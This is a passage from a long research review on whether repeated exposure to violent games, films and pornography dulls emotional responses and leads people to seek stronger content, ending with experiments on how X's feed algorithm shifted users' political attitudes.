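Krahé (2015) explains in *Abstumpfung gegenüber Gewalt und Leid* (roughly, "Growing numb to violence and suffering") that people originally respond to violence with fear and an urge to get away. This response is probably innate, and it prepares the body to flee. The psychologists Nicholas Carnagey, Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman argue that it fades with repeated exposure. Their definition of desensitization, quoted in *Study: Violent videos desensitize people* (Medical Xpress, 2006), covers only emotion-related bodily reactions to real violence. In their model, as summarized in *Desensitized gamers?*, weaker reactions could in turn make people less helpful and more antisocial.

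In *The effect of video game violence on psychological desensitization*, Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman (2007) tested the model on college students (257, according to GameSpot's *Study: Game violence has desensitizing effect*). Each student played one of eight games for 20 minutes. CBS News reported that four were violent, including Mortal Kombat and Duke Nukem, and four were not, including a pinball game. The students then watched ten minutes of footage of real shootings, prison fights, police confrontations and courtroom outbursts. Those who had played a violent game had lower heart rates and lower skin conductance while watching than the others.

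Right after playing, the two groups had similar readings, so the difference probably wasn't just excitement or fatigue left over from the games. But a fighting game differs from pinball in many ways besides violence. Staude-Müller, Bliesener and Luthmann (2008), in *Hostile and Hardened?*, avoided this problem by having 42 men play a more violent or a less violent version of the same game for 20 minutes. The men's reported emotions did not differ between versions, but Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *The Myth of Blunted Gamers*, count the study among those that found weaker heart or skin responses. As noted earlier, other experiments of this kind found no difference.

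In *This is your brain on violent video games*, Engelhardt, Bartholow and colleagues (2011) looked for the effect in brain activity. They measured the P3, an electrical response that begins about 0.3 seconds after someone sees a picture and is larger when the picture matters more to them. From a pool of more than 2,000 students, they randomly chose 35 with high exposure to violent games and 35 with low exposure. Each student played a violent or nonviolent game for 25 minutes, then looked at neutral photographs, such as a man on a bicycle, and violent ones, such as a man holding a gun in another man's mouth. The table shows the average P3 to violent photographs, in microvolts, for the 64 students with usable data.

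| Usual exposure to violent games | After a nonviolent game | After a violent game |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| High | 7.8 | 9.1 |

Among students with low exposure, the response was 3.5 microvolts smaller after a violent game. This is a difference of 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85), and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Among students with high exposure, the response was larger after a violent game, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

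High-exposure students had small responses whichever game they played. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that these students may already have been so desensitized that another 25 minutes made no difference. Alternatively, something else about them may both draw them to violent games and reduce their response, in which case the games may have had no effect.

Later studies using brain recordings gave mixed results. *Desensitized gamers?* describes an experiment in which 40 minutes of violent play reduced men's P3 to pictures of painful situations, but only in men who didn't usually play violent games. When members of the same team tested 56 boys aged 12 to 16, the P3 didn't change. Another, slower brain response to painful pictures weakened a little after 40 minutes of Call of Duty, but the gap between responses to painful and harmless pictures didn't shrink. This experiment had no nonviolent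 game for comparison and took about two hours, so tiredness or boredom may explain the weaker response.

A brain-scanning study comes closer to what a feed does. In *Repeated Exposure to Media Violence Is Associated with Diminished Response*, 14 volunteers watched a series of short movie clips. Some showed shootings, stabbings and other assaults, while others showed terrified faces or harmless activities such as dancing, for comparison. With repeated exposure to violence, a network connecting frontal and emotional areas of the brain responded less. However, the researchers describe this network as one that holds other responses back, so its weaker response doesn't directly show that the volunteers felt less distress.

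### People who already play or watch a lot

Many studies compare people who already differ in how much media violence they consume. In one led by Krahé, 303 undergraduates reported their media habits. Two weeks later, they watched a violent film clip while researchers measured their skin conductance. Students who used more violent media reacted less to the clip.

Other comparisons found no evidence of desensitization. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization on Empathy*, scanned the brains of 18 men who played violent games a lot and 17 who played them little. The two groups' responses to pictures of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations did not differ significantly. Gao and colleagues infer that researchers have overrated desensitization, but the study was too small to support this. Even in a single test, a comparison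 of groups this size can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

These comparisons also can't show what caused a difference. Kühn and colleagues point out that people who aren't very sensitive to violence may enjoy violent games more and therefore play them more. Heckman illustrated this problem with urns, and the catalyst model predicts this kind of self-selection.

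A 2010 meta-analysis led by Anderson pooled the available studies of violent games. *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (Lengersdorff et al., 2023) gives its estimate for empathy and desensitization as a correlation of 0.194, equivalent to d ≈ 0.4. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen exposed person would react less than a randomly chosen unexposed person about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. But *Kill the Enemy* describes the meta-analysis as showing only short-term effects, and notes that long-term studies were already lacking when it was done.

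Several later meta-analyses also found small but consistent harmful effects on aggression and empathy, according to Lengersdorff and colleagues. Critics, including Christopher Ferguson, reply that selective reporting and biased analysis produced these results. Publication bias is the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect and pass over those that don't, and it distorts small studies most. In Engelhardt and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the low-exposure comparison had only about 16 students per group. With groups that small, a difference must reach about d = 0.72 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.4, only about one such study in five would find a significant effect, and every one that did would overstate its size by at least 80 percent.

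Engelhardt and colleagues' result may still be real, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval around their estimate of 0.85 runs from about 0.1 to 1.6, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to enormous.

### Playing for weeks

To find out whether violent games have a lasting effect, Kühn and colleagues recruited 90 adults who rarely or never played video games. They randomly assigned them to play Grand Theft Auto V, play The Sims 3, a nonviolent game about everyday life, or play nothing. They told the two gaming groups to play for about 30 minutes a day for eight weeks, or 28 hours in total. Before the eight weeks, just after them and again two months later, they scanned participants' brains while showing them pictures of hands using tools. Some pictures showed the hands unharmed, and others showed them getting hurt,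 for example while cutting a cucumber.

After some participants dropped out, the analysis included 26 people who had played Grand Theft Auto, 24 who had played The Sims and 30 who had played neither. Kühn and colleagues ran 40 statistical tests on areas of the brain that respond to other people's pain. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The differences that were significant before the correction didn't fit a dulled response in the violent-game group.

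Kühn and colleagues call this strong evidence against desensitization, but it has several weaknesses, most of which Lengersdorff and colleagues identify. The two games differ in much more than violence. The researchers did not control how long people played or whether they did anything violent, and the violent game also lets players just drive around. A nonsignificant result can mean only that an experiment was too imprecise to find an effect. The pictures were also mild and showed no blood, so they tested sympathy for someone having a kitchen accident more than horror at an attack.

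Lengersdorff and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid most of these problems. They recruited 89 men aged 18 to 35 who had not played a violent game for at least a year. Each man played a modified version of Grand Theft Auto V in seven one-hour laboratory sessions over two weeks. The 45 men in the violent group earned a small bonus for killing as many other characters as they could with a close-combat weapon. Their version included realistic blood, injuries and screams. The other 44 men played a version without any violence and earned the same bonus for photographing characters. On average, men in the violent group killed about 2,845 characters each, and men in the other group took about 3,055 photographs each.

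Before and after the two weeks, each participant watched a man who was working with the researchers appear to receive electric shocks, some painful and some painless. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how painful each shock was for him and how unpleasant it was to watch. On average, they rated the painful shocks 56 points higher than the painless ones for pain and 35 points higher for unpleasantness. If the violent game had dulled the men's empathy, these differences should have shrunk more in the group that played it. The second test took place at least 24 hours after the last gaming session, so that any immediate effects of playing had time to wear off.

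Lengersdorff and colleagues analyzed the results with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if an effect exists by their probability if it doesn't. By convention, a factor above 3 is evidence for an effect, one below 1/3 is evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. The factor was 0.324 for ratings of the other man's pain and 0.130 for the men's own discomfort, so the data were 3.1 and 7.7 times more likely if the game had no effect than if it had one. If an effect and no effect were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect would rise to about 76 percent based on the first result alone, or 89 percent based on the second alone.

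The evidence against an effect from the first rating is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the gap shrank by 1.56 points more in the violent group, but this appears to be an error. The analysis codes group, session and type of shock as −1 or 1, so the difference between the groups is eight times the coefficient of −0.78, or about 6 points. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, runs from a 15-point loss of empathy to a gain of about 3 points. The correction doesn't change the Bayes factor, but it means a modest effect is still possible.

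After the second shock test, the men looked at violent and neutral pictures, both real photographs and images from the game. They rated the violent pictures far more unpleasant than the neutral ones, by an average of 74 points. The group that had played the violent game reacted no less strongly than the other group and, if anything, slightly more. The Bayes factor was 0.151, meaning the data were 6.6 times more likely if the game had not blunted the men's response than if it had.

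The researchers gave the picture test only once, because an earlier round might have revealed the purpose of the experiment. Without a measurement from before the men played, it was harder to detect a change. Lengersdorff and colleagues ran simulations to estimate what each test would report if violent games had a true effect of d = 0.3:

| Measure | Evidence for an effect | Inconclusive | Evidence for no effect |
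|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the other man's pain | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Rating of one's own discomfort at his pain | 85% | 14% | under 1% |
| Brain response to his pain | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| Rating of violent pictures | 25% | 57% | 18% |

Participants' ratings of their own discomfort were therefore by far the most informative measure. If playing had reduced those ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would almost certainly not have produced evidence of no effect. The picture test could have wrongly produced evidence against an effect of that size about one time in six. That error rate matters here because scrolling through a violent feed is much more like looking at violent pictures than like watching a man receive shocks. The experiment makes a large dulling effect on responses to violent images unlikely, but doesn't rule out a small one.

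### Why the results conflict

Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Most of the experiments that found weaker responses tested people within minutes of playing. According to Lengersdorff and colleagues, people may then still be stressed or thinking about what they saw, and these effects can last minutes or hours. The players may also have habituated and then recovered by the next day, as the cat does when the bell stops ringing for a while. Either explanation would produce a weaker response after 20 minutes of play and a normal one a day after the last session.

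The General Aggression Model also predicts that repeatedly seeing violence in the enjoyable setting of a game desensitizes players in the long run by gradually extinguishing their aversive reaction. The longer experiments count against that prediction even if the short-term findings are correct.

Temporary dulling could still affect what someone watches during a single evening. In the toy model from earlier, content escalates across sessions because the viewer recovers only a little between them. If viewers recovered completely overnight, a feed could become more violent over an evening but would have to start again from the same level the next day.

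Supporters of the desensitization model can object that the longer experiments used too little violence. Seven hours in two weeks is much less than the 16 hours that habitual gamers may play in the same time, and many of them have played for years. But the experiments that found an effect used even less. Kühn and colleagues calculated that participants in the experiments covered by two major meta-analyses played for an average of 22 minutes. If 20 minutes of violence were enough to start a lasting change, seven hours should have produced a larger one. Desensitization might take hundreds of hours, but the 20-minute experiments can't show that either.

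The choice of participants leaves more room for doubt. Lengersdorff and colleagues tested only men who had avoided violent games for at least a year, and such men might be unusually resistant to the games' effects. The researchers compared the men's scores on an empathy questionnaire with those of 132 other young men. The participants were no more empathetic, but they could have been unusual in other ways. The researchers also paid participants to kill characters, which may affect people differently from playing because they want to.

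Children might react differently from adults, and few studies have tested them. *Kill the Enemy* notes that the more influential studies selected people who began playing after the age of eight or had never played, although many children now start before they are two. It describes early childhood as a likely time for violent games to have lasting effects, but cites no experiment showing that they do. The evidence from 56 boys aged 12 to 16 is also limited, because only six had never played a violent game, which made it hard to compare players with non-players.

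*Desensitized gamers?* reports that most studies recording electrical brain activity in adults found some desensitization, while more recent brain-scanning studies mostly did not. The results may differ partly because the two methods measure different things. A smaller P3 response in the electrical recordings suggests that people are paying less attention to a picture, which isn't quite the same as being less upset by it.

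The scans in Lengersdorff and colleagues' experiment were also unreliable. Men who showed a stronger than average brain response to another person's pain in the first session were no more likely to do so in the second, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.77 and 0.91 for their ratings. Lengersdorff and colleagues argue that an unreliable measure can still reveal a difference between groups if the average shifts, but accept that the shift is harder to detect. They would not consider the brain results convincing on their own. The same caution applies to Kühn and colleagues' study, which relied entirely on scans.

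### The debate since 2017

In *The Myth of Blunted Gamers*, Kühn and colleagues challenge a 2017 review by an American Psychological Association task force. The task force had concluded that violent video games are a risk factor for harmful outcomes, including greater desensitization and less empathy. According to Kühn and colleagues, it relied on comparisons between habitual players and other people, which can't establish cause. The review also came out before either of the longer experiments.

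Outside researchers have since taken a more favorable view of games. In *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*, Roy and Coll (2024) call Lengersdorff and colleagues' results solid evidence that brief use of violent games doesn't desensitize men with little gaming experience. They add that violent games by themselves seem to have little or no substantial effect on people's emotional and social lives, citing a 2020 reanalysis of the task force's findings. But they say it is unclear whether the result holds for women or for people already drawn to violent games. A personalized feed would probably show the most violence to the second group.

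Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* (Ubaradka and Khanganba, 2025) compared 27 people who played violent games for at least two hours a day with 27 who spent at least that long watching violent films and shows. It tested how well both groups recognized emotions in faces and found no bias. The study had no group that avoided violent media, so it can't show whether violent media had dulled both groups' responses. The test also measured only whether people recognized an emotion such as fear in a face, not whether seeing it disturbed them.

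*From exposure to identification*, a 2026 study of violent films and young Malayali people in India, still treats desensitization as a serious concern. According to the study, its links with repeated exposure may be modest and vary with the length of exposure, the study design and the person.

### From games to real suffering

Habituation can be specific to its context, as noted earlier, so people whose reactions to violent games have dulled might still be as upset as anyone by a real attack. Several of the experiments tested whether the dulling carries over to real violence. Carnagey and colleagues used footage of real violence, and Engelhardt and colleagues used photographs of real scenes. Their results suggest that some dulling does carry over from a game, at least for a few minutes.

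The longer experiments compared real and game-like images. Kühn and colleagues redrew their photographs in the style of Grand Theft Auto and found no dulled response to either version. Lengersdorff and colleagues found no sign that the violent game had dulled reactions to game violence in particular, with a Bayes factor of 0.094. The experiments are therefore unlikely to have missed a lasting effect because they used the wrong kind of picture.

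Whether the dulled response carries over to real suffering is the most important question for someone worried about how people treat each other. But escalation in a feed requires only that viewers get used to videos, since the feed can only show them more videos. The experiments with film clips are therefore more relevant to feeds than you might expect from their small samples and short duration, and evidence about empathy for a person in pain is less relevant.

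### What people would watch next

Nearly all of these studies measured distress, empathy or a bodily reaction to pictures that the researchers had chosen, not what participants chose to watch next. Even a large drop in distress would therefore not show whether tastes had changed. Conversely, a person can come to enjoy violent films for their plots or stunts while staying just as sensitive to suffering.

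After the final scan, the researchers could easily have offered each man the same list of films, some more violent than others, and let him pick one to watch. But with about 45 men in each group, each making one choice, they could have reliably detected only a very large change, such as a rise from 25 to 53 percent in the share choosing a violent film. Detecting a shift of a few percentage points would have required thousands of people, as the earlier calculations showed.

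*Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, discussed earlier, followed what Chinese students went on to watch or play. But the researchers tested a link through aggression rather than through a weaker emotional response, so the study can't show whether dulled viewers look for more violence. Fanti and colleagues tracked people's enjoyment as well as their distress while they watched violent scenes, and enjoyment is closer to what viewers want.

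## Does a dulled response make people seek stronger content?

A viewer who no longer flinches at street fights might look for more violent videos, keep watching street fights more comfortably, or get bored and watch something else. Only the first is escalation. Few researchers have tested which of these happens, and most of them measured responses other than what people chose to watch, such as how much they enjoyed violence or whether they would let a child watch it. The most direct tests come from research on pornography, where psychologists proposed in the 1980s that people move on to stronger material as they get used to milder material.

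### Enjoying violence more

In *Desensitization to media violence over a short period of time* (2009), Fanti and colleagues had people watch nine violent movie scenes and nine comedy scenes. As participants saw more violent scenes, they reported sympathizing less with the victims and enjoying the violence more. These changes followed a curve, whereas the change in responses to comedy was closer to a straight line. Participants' general aggressiveness was related to their first responses but not to how their responses changed, so the effect doesn't seem limited to aggressive people.

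This fits the idea that distress holds enjoyment back and that enjoyment rises as distress fades. It fits less well with the idea that people come to need stronger material, because viewers who enjoy violent scenes more with repetition have a good reason to keep watching similar ones. In the toy model from earlier, by contrast, a clip of fixed intensity gets duller as the viewer grows used to it. Both could be true at different times, with enjoyment rising while distress fades and then falling as the excitement wears off too, but one short study can't show that. Ending the study with one much milder scene and one much stronger one would have helped to show whether the intensity people liked best had moved up.

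### Letting children watch

Two experiments measured acceptance among parents. *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* describes one in which 1,000 American parents watched three pairs of short movie scenes, either violent or sexual, and gave the minimum age at which a child should see each film. From the start to the end of the experiment, the average age fell from 16.9 to 13.9 for violence and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. Parents also became more willing to let their own child see the films, and those who often watched movies loosened their standards for violence more readily.

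The scenes came in random order, so the later ones were no milder on average. But every parent saw a series of such scenes and may have judged each one against those they had just watched. That would be a change in how they used the scale, one of the look-alikes described earlier.

*Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that habituation may not be the main cause. The researchers showed 610 parents four 90-second clips of gun violence, with the blood and suffering edited out. Half saw violence that seemed justified, such as characters defending themselves or others, and half saw violence that seemed less justified. After each clip, parents reported how upset they felt, how justified the character was, and whether their child could see the film.

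Parents in both groups became more upset as they watched, so their distress hadn't dulled. Yet compared with the other group, those who saw justified violence became more willing to let their child see the films. The more justified a parent found the violence, the more their restrictions loosened from clip to clip, but their level of distress did not predict this loosening. The extra shift was small, lowering the minimum age by an estimated 0.08 years, or about a month, with each further clip. Still, the experiment shows that people can come to accept something without getting used to it emotionally.

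Accepting violent content is also different from wanting it. A parent may decide that a shoot-out is fine for a 15-year-old and have no interest in watching one. Acceptance could affect the supply of violent films more than the demand for them. The first experiment's report suggests that the people who rate films for the industry may be getting desensitized too. If so, films for teenagers could become more violent even without demand from teenagers.

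### The spiral between violent media and aggression

Other researchers have tracked what young people go on to watch. In *Violent Media Content and Aggressiveness in Adolescents*, Slater, Henry and colleagues (2003) proposed that aggressive teenagers choose violent media, which makes them more aggressive, and that they then choose still more of it. They called this a downward spiral, and researchers now also call it the reinforcing-spiral model. The first step, in which aggressive teenagers choose violent media, is called selection.

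Slater and colleagues surveyed 2,550 students from 20 American middle schools up to four times over two years. Students reported how often they watched action movies, played shooting games and visited websites that described or recommended violence. They also answered six questions about aggressive thoughts, values and behavior. Average use of violent media rose from 2.67 to 2.85 on a five-point scale over the four surveys, and aggressiveness rose from 1.37 to 1.53 on a four-point scale.

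Slater and colleagues initially found both halves of the spiral. Students who used more violent media at one survey were more aggressive at the next, and more aggressive students later used more violent media. After the researchers adjusted for each student's average level across the surveys, media use still had a small effect on later aggressiveness. One extra point on the media scale predicted a rise of 0.034 points in aggressiveness, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The effect of aggressiveness on later media use disappeared, falling from 0.043 to −0.002.

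Aggressive students used more violent media throughout the study, but a student who became more aggressive than usual didn't go on to use more at the next survey. The original association came from lasting differences between students. Students high in sensation seeking also used much more violent media, but their use didn't grow any faster than other students'.

Later studies have mixed results on whether aggression predicts later use of violent media. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, the Chinese study described earlier, found that it did between the second and third surveys. But the paper also cites a four-year study and another Chinese study in which violent media predicted aggression but aggression did not predict violent media use. The paper used a standard method that doesn't separate lasting differences between students from changes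 within individual students, and Slater and colleagues' results show how much that can matter.

The newest dispute is about this separation. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, defend their earlier two-year study of Czech adolescents, which measured empathy as well as aggression. Teng and Bushman had reanalyzed the data and found, in one version of their model, that playing more violent games predicted lower empathy later. Lacko and colleagues reply that this effect disappears when the model assumes that the relationships between variables stay the same throughout the study, or when it accounts for the students' initial aggression.

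They also tried several ways of scoring how violent a student's games were. The results varied somewhat, but no scoring method consistently supported either desensitization or selection. Teng and Bushman argue that most of the effect may build up before such a study begins, leaving little change to observe. Lacko and colleagues, defending their own conclusions, answer that older students should then have differed from younger ones in ways that neither team found.

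Even a clear spiral would be only indirect evidence about escalation in a feed. Slater and colleagues measured how often students used violent media, not how violent it was, and someone can watch twice as many action movies without wanting bloodier ones. Like the Chinese study, theirs tested a link through aggression rather than through a weakened response.

### What people chose after weeks of exposure

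Zillmann (1986), in *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography*, reviews the experiments that came closest to testing what people choose. In the earliest (Howard, Reifler and Liptzin, 1971), male college students attended 15 half-hour sessions over three weeks. For the first ten sessions, they could choose freely among sexual films, photographs and texts, as well as nonsexual material. Their strong initial interest in the films faded quickly, and they said they were bored. Their physical arousal also weakened, and it had only partly recovered eight weeks later.

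Zillmann objects that the men had probably run out of new films. They also recorded their own choices, so they may have avoided looking too eager. These objections are reasonable, but when the researchers brought in new material after the tenth session, interest didn't return to its original level. The experiment supports habituation, some of it lasting weeks. It provides little evidence about escalation, because the researchers didn't test whether bored men would choose something stronger.

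Zillmann and Jennings Bryant then ran an experiment in which men and women watched films in six weekly sessions. Some saw only common, nonviolent pornography, some saw only innocuous films, and others saw a mixture. A week after the last session, the blood pressure of those who had seen the most pornography responded least to more of the same. The effect carried over partly to milder material but not to unfamiliar kinds. The heaviest viewers were also less repelled by what they saw. This didn't make them enjoy the common kind more, but they rated the uncommon kinds more favorably than other participants did.

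In a later experiment, Zillmann and Bryant tested whether exposure to pornography affects what people choose to watch. Participants again spent an hour a week for six weeks watching either common pornography or innocuous films. Two weeks afterward, they returned to the laboratory, were told there would be a delay, and were invited to watch a cassette while they waited. The cassettes included ordinary films, common pornography and less common kinds, some of them violent. The researchers secretly recorded what people watched.

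Those who had spent six weeks with common pornography now showed almost no interest in it. The men turned almost entirely to the less common kinds, and the women did too, but much less. This study has the best design in this section for testing whether preferences changed, because everyone chose from the same options, nobody knew their choices were part of the study, and the exposure had ended two weeks earlier.

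It still doesn't settle why people switched. Zillmann offers two reasons, that they had satisfied their curiosity about the common kind and that it no longer excited them. A bored viewer looks for something different, as in the rotation between car chases and cooking videos described earlier, while an escalating viewer looks for something stronger. The less common kinds were both. To separate the two, the menu would need something unfamiliar that was no stronger than what people had been watching. For a viewer who has watched boxing for six weeks, fencing could play that role:

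| Option | If the viewer is bored with boxing | If the viewer needs something stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | loses appeal | loses appeal |
| Fencing | gains appeal | gains little or nothing |
| Street fights | gain about as much as fencing | gain much more than fencing |

Zillmann and Bryant's menu had no equivalent of fencing. It did include ordinary films, and the men almost never picked them, so they weren't simply tired of sexual material. But they could see an ordinary film any evening, and in the 1980s they rarely had the chance to watch the unusual cassettes on offer. The earlier experiment gives some support to each explanation. The unfamiliar kinds kept their full effect on blood pressure, which suggests that people get used to each kind separately. But people also came to like the unfamiliar kinds more, which wouldn't happen if watching one kind didn't affect how much they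 liked another.

A single visit also can't show how people's preferences change later. Zillmann expected most people to advance to extreme material, but added that they might then reach a dead end and go back to whatever had pleased them most. In that case, the shift would be long but temporary. The results may not apply to people in general, because many of the nonstudent recruits withdrew when they learned what the study involved.

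### A two-year test of the content progression thesis

The content progression thesis is the claim that people move from milder to more extreme pornography as they grow used to it. Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) describe *Testing the content progression thesis* as the first study to test this claim directly by following the same people over time. They surveyed high school students in and around Zagreb, Croatia, online five times, about six months apart. They analyzed responses from 248 boys who had answered at least three of the surveys and whose average age at the start was 16.

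The boys reported how often they used pornography on an eight-point scale. They also answered two yes/no questions about whether the material they usually used involved coercion or suffering. The share answering yes was highest in the first survey, at 8.1 percent, and lowest in the fourth, at 4.6 percent, although overall use rose slightly. Boys whose use grew faster were no more likely than others to move toward violent or coercive material. If the thesis were right, the share answering yes should have grown, especially among boys whose use was growing.

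Boys who used pornography more often at the start showed a smaller decline in their use of such material (r = 0.40). Landripet and colleagues think heavier users may have more varied tastes. Heavy use could also have slowed a decline that would otherwise have happened as the boys grew up. This study doesn't show which explanation is right.

If all 248 boys had answered every time, the drop from 8.1 to 4.6 percent would be a drop from about 20 boys to about 11. The two yes/no questions also couldn't detect a move from mildly to severely violent material, or toward extreme material of any other kind. About 1,100 boys registered for the study, but most didn't answer enough surveys to be included. The sample was too small to examine the heaviest users separately, and they may be the only ones who escalate.

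Desensitization could even have produced the decline. Landripet and colleagues note that the boys may have changed their minds about what counts as coercive or violent as they became more experienced. In an experiment Zillmann describes, men watched a violent film on each of five days, and the same films seemed less violent to them when shown last than when shown first. If boys who watch a lot of violent material stop noticing the violence, they might truthfully say they don't watch any while watching the same things as before.

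For these reasons, the study is better evidence against a large, general shift than against a small one or one confined to a few people. It does have an important advantage over the cassette experiment, because stronger material was easy to find online by 2015, when the surveys began, so supply probably didn't limit what the boys used. Most reported that their usual use included no violent or coercive material, and the group as a whole didn't move toward it over two years.

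### Asking people whether they have escalated

Many people say they have escalated. In *Online Sex Addiction*, a study based on interviews with men seeking treatment, most participants described growing tolerance, and only three reported none. Many spent increasing amounts of time, while some moved to more intense material. Those who spent increasing amounts of time usually reached a point where they had had enough, stopped for a few weeks and then started again, as you would expect from satiation with recovery. *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* reports similar accounts from 67 people who considered their own use a problem.

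These accounts show that some people experience escalation, and the accounts describe it in more detail than any survey does. But people who seek help or volunteer for a study of problem use are more likely than others to report escalation, so interviews with them can't show how often ordinary users escalate.

Larger surveys cover more typical users, but only at one point in time. Ince, Albertella and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,356 American and 944 British men for *Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use*. Men who said they needed more and more pornography also tended to say they had moved to more extreme kinds, and this link was about equally strong in both countries. The researchers measured the move with a single item on how often respondents had gradually watched more extreme material "because the porn I watched before was less satisfying".

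That wording combines a change in viewing with an explanation for it, so a man who moved to more extreme material out of curiosity, or because a website kept suggesting it, can't answer accurately. Someone who believes that pornography works like a drug may remember his own history that way. Lehmiller, in *Do Porn Users Seek Out More Extreme Content Over Time?*, similarly criticizes the earlier studies that supported the thesis. They all surveyed people once and relied on their memories of how their use had changed, which can't establish cause and effect.

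Even if people accurately remember watching stronger material, a dulled response may not be the reason they did. *Crossing the Line*, a 2026 study of escalating use, compares the process to tolerance but also names sexual sensation seeking as a key factor, though it notes that findings on this trait and pornography use are mixed. Someone high in that trait might have liked the stronger material all along. To test the second link properly, researchers would have to measure people's responses first and the same people's choices later, then check whether those whose responses weakened most went on to choose stronger material. None of the studies described here did this.

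### Why a more violent industry doesn't show that viewers changed

People often cite the long-term trend in media as evidence of escalation. The US film industry introduced the PG-13 rating in 1984 to warn parents about content that might disturb younger children. According to Romer and colleagues, PG-13 films now contain more gun violence than R-rated films, which children under 17 can see only with an adult.

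Pornography shows a similar trend, at least recently. Eran Shor and Xuanchi Liu analyzed 255 of the most-viewed videos uploaded to one large website between 2000 and 2024, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Aggression in pornography has tripled over 25 years, study finds*. The share showing visible physical aggression rose from about 20 percent in the early 2000s to between 55 and 60 percent in the last decade. Most of the increase came from relatively mild acts, though some more serious acts also became more common. Aggression against a performer who clearly resisted or showed distress stayed rare, at 1.6 percent of the whole sample.

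These facts describe films and videos, and they can change for several reasons even if every viewer's preferences stay the same. One reason is a change in how films are rated. Romer and colleagues report that the PG-13 category has expanded to include films that would once have been rated R. Moving a violent film from R to PG-13 makes the average PG-13 film more violent, even though the film itself hasn't changed.

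A change in the mix of viewers can also raise the share of views that go to aggressive videos. Suppose 20 out of 100 people prefer aggressive videos, the other 80 prefer something else, and everyone watches one video a week. Aggressive videos then get 20 percent of the views. If the 20 start watching six videos a week each and the others still watch one, aggressive videos get 120 out of 200 views, or 60 percent. Their share has tripled, though nobody's preferences have changed. New viewers with different tastes could have the same effect, as could producers who add aggression to videos that people watch for other reasons.

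The lack of a trend doesn't show that individual viewers' tastes stay the same, either. Landripet and colleagues count an earlier analysis, also led by Shor, as further evidence against the content progression thesis because it found no consistent rise in violent content over about a decade. But each viewer could move toward stronger material over time while newcomers with milder tastes kept the average steady. Similarly, the average age of students at a university barely changes from year to year, even though every student gets older, because new ones keep arriving.

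## Do recommendation feeds change users' tastes and opinions?

Unlike trends in films and videos, experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds can show whether individual viewers have changed. Most of these experiments measured political opinions, which are only a rough guide to what people want to watch. In one, seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed made people's views slightly more conservative. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube mostly found no change in attitudes, though several of them were designed to answer a different question.

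### The experiment on X

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts a user followed. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without the company's cooperation.

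They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85 percent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The study consisted of two experiments. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched the algorithm on. About 3,760 others had been using the algorithmic feed, and roughly half of them switched it off. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between those who switched and those who kept their original feed. For the attitude measures, positive numbers mean more conservative views or, on Ukraine, more pro-Kremlin ones.

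| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them.

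An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen person who switched the algorithm on would have more conservative attitudes than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. The difference is easier to see on single questions. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

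Party loyalty did not change measurably. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from the University of St. Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Gauthier and colleagues had some participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 42 percent in the chronological feed. The shares were 27 and 22 percent for political activists, and 11 and 27 percent for news organizations. The algorithmic feed boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, which could explain why opinions moved in a conservative direction.

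### Changed preferences or changed subscriptions?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists. Their posts would then keep appearing even in the chronological feed. People who had used the algorithm for years already followed such accounts, so switching it off left much of the political content they saw unchanged.

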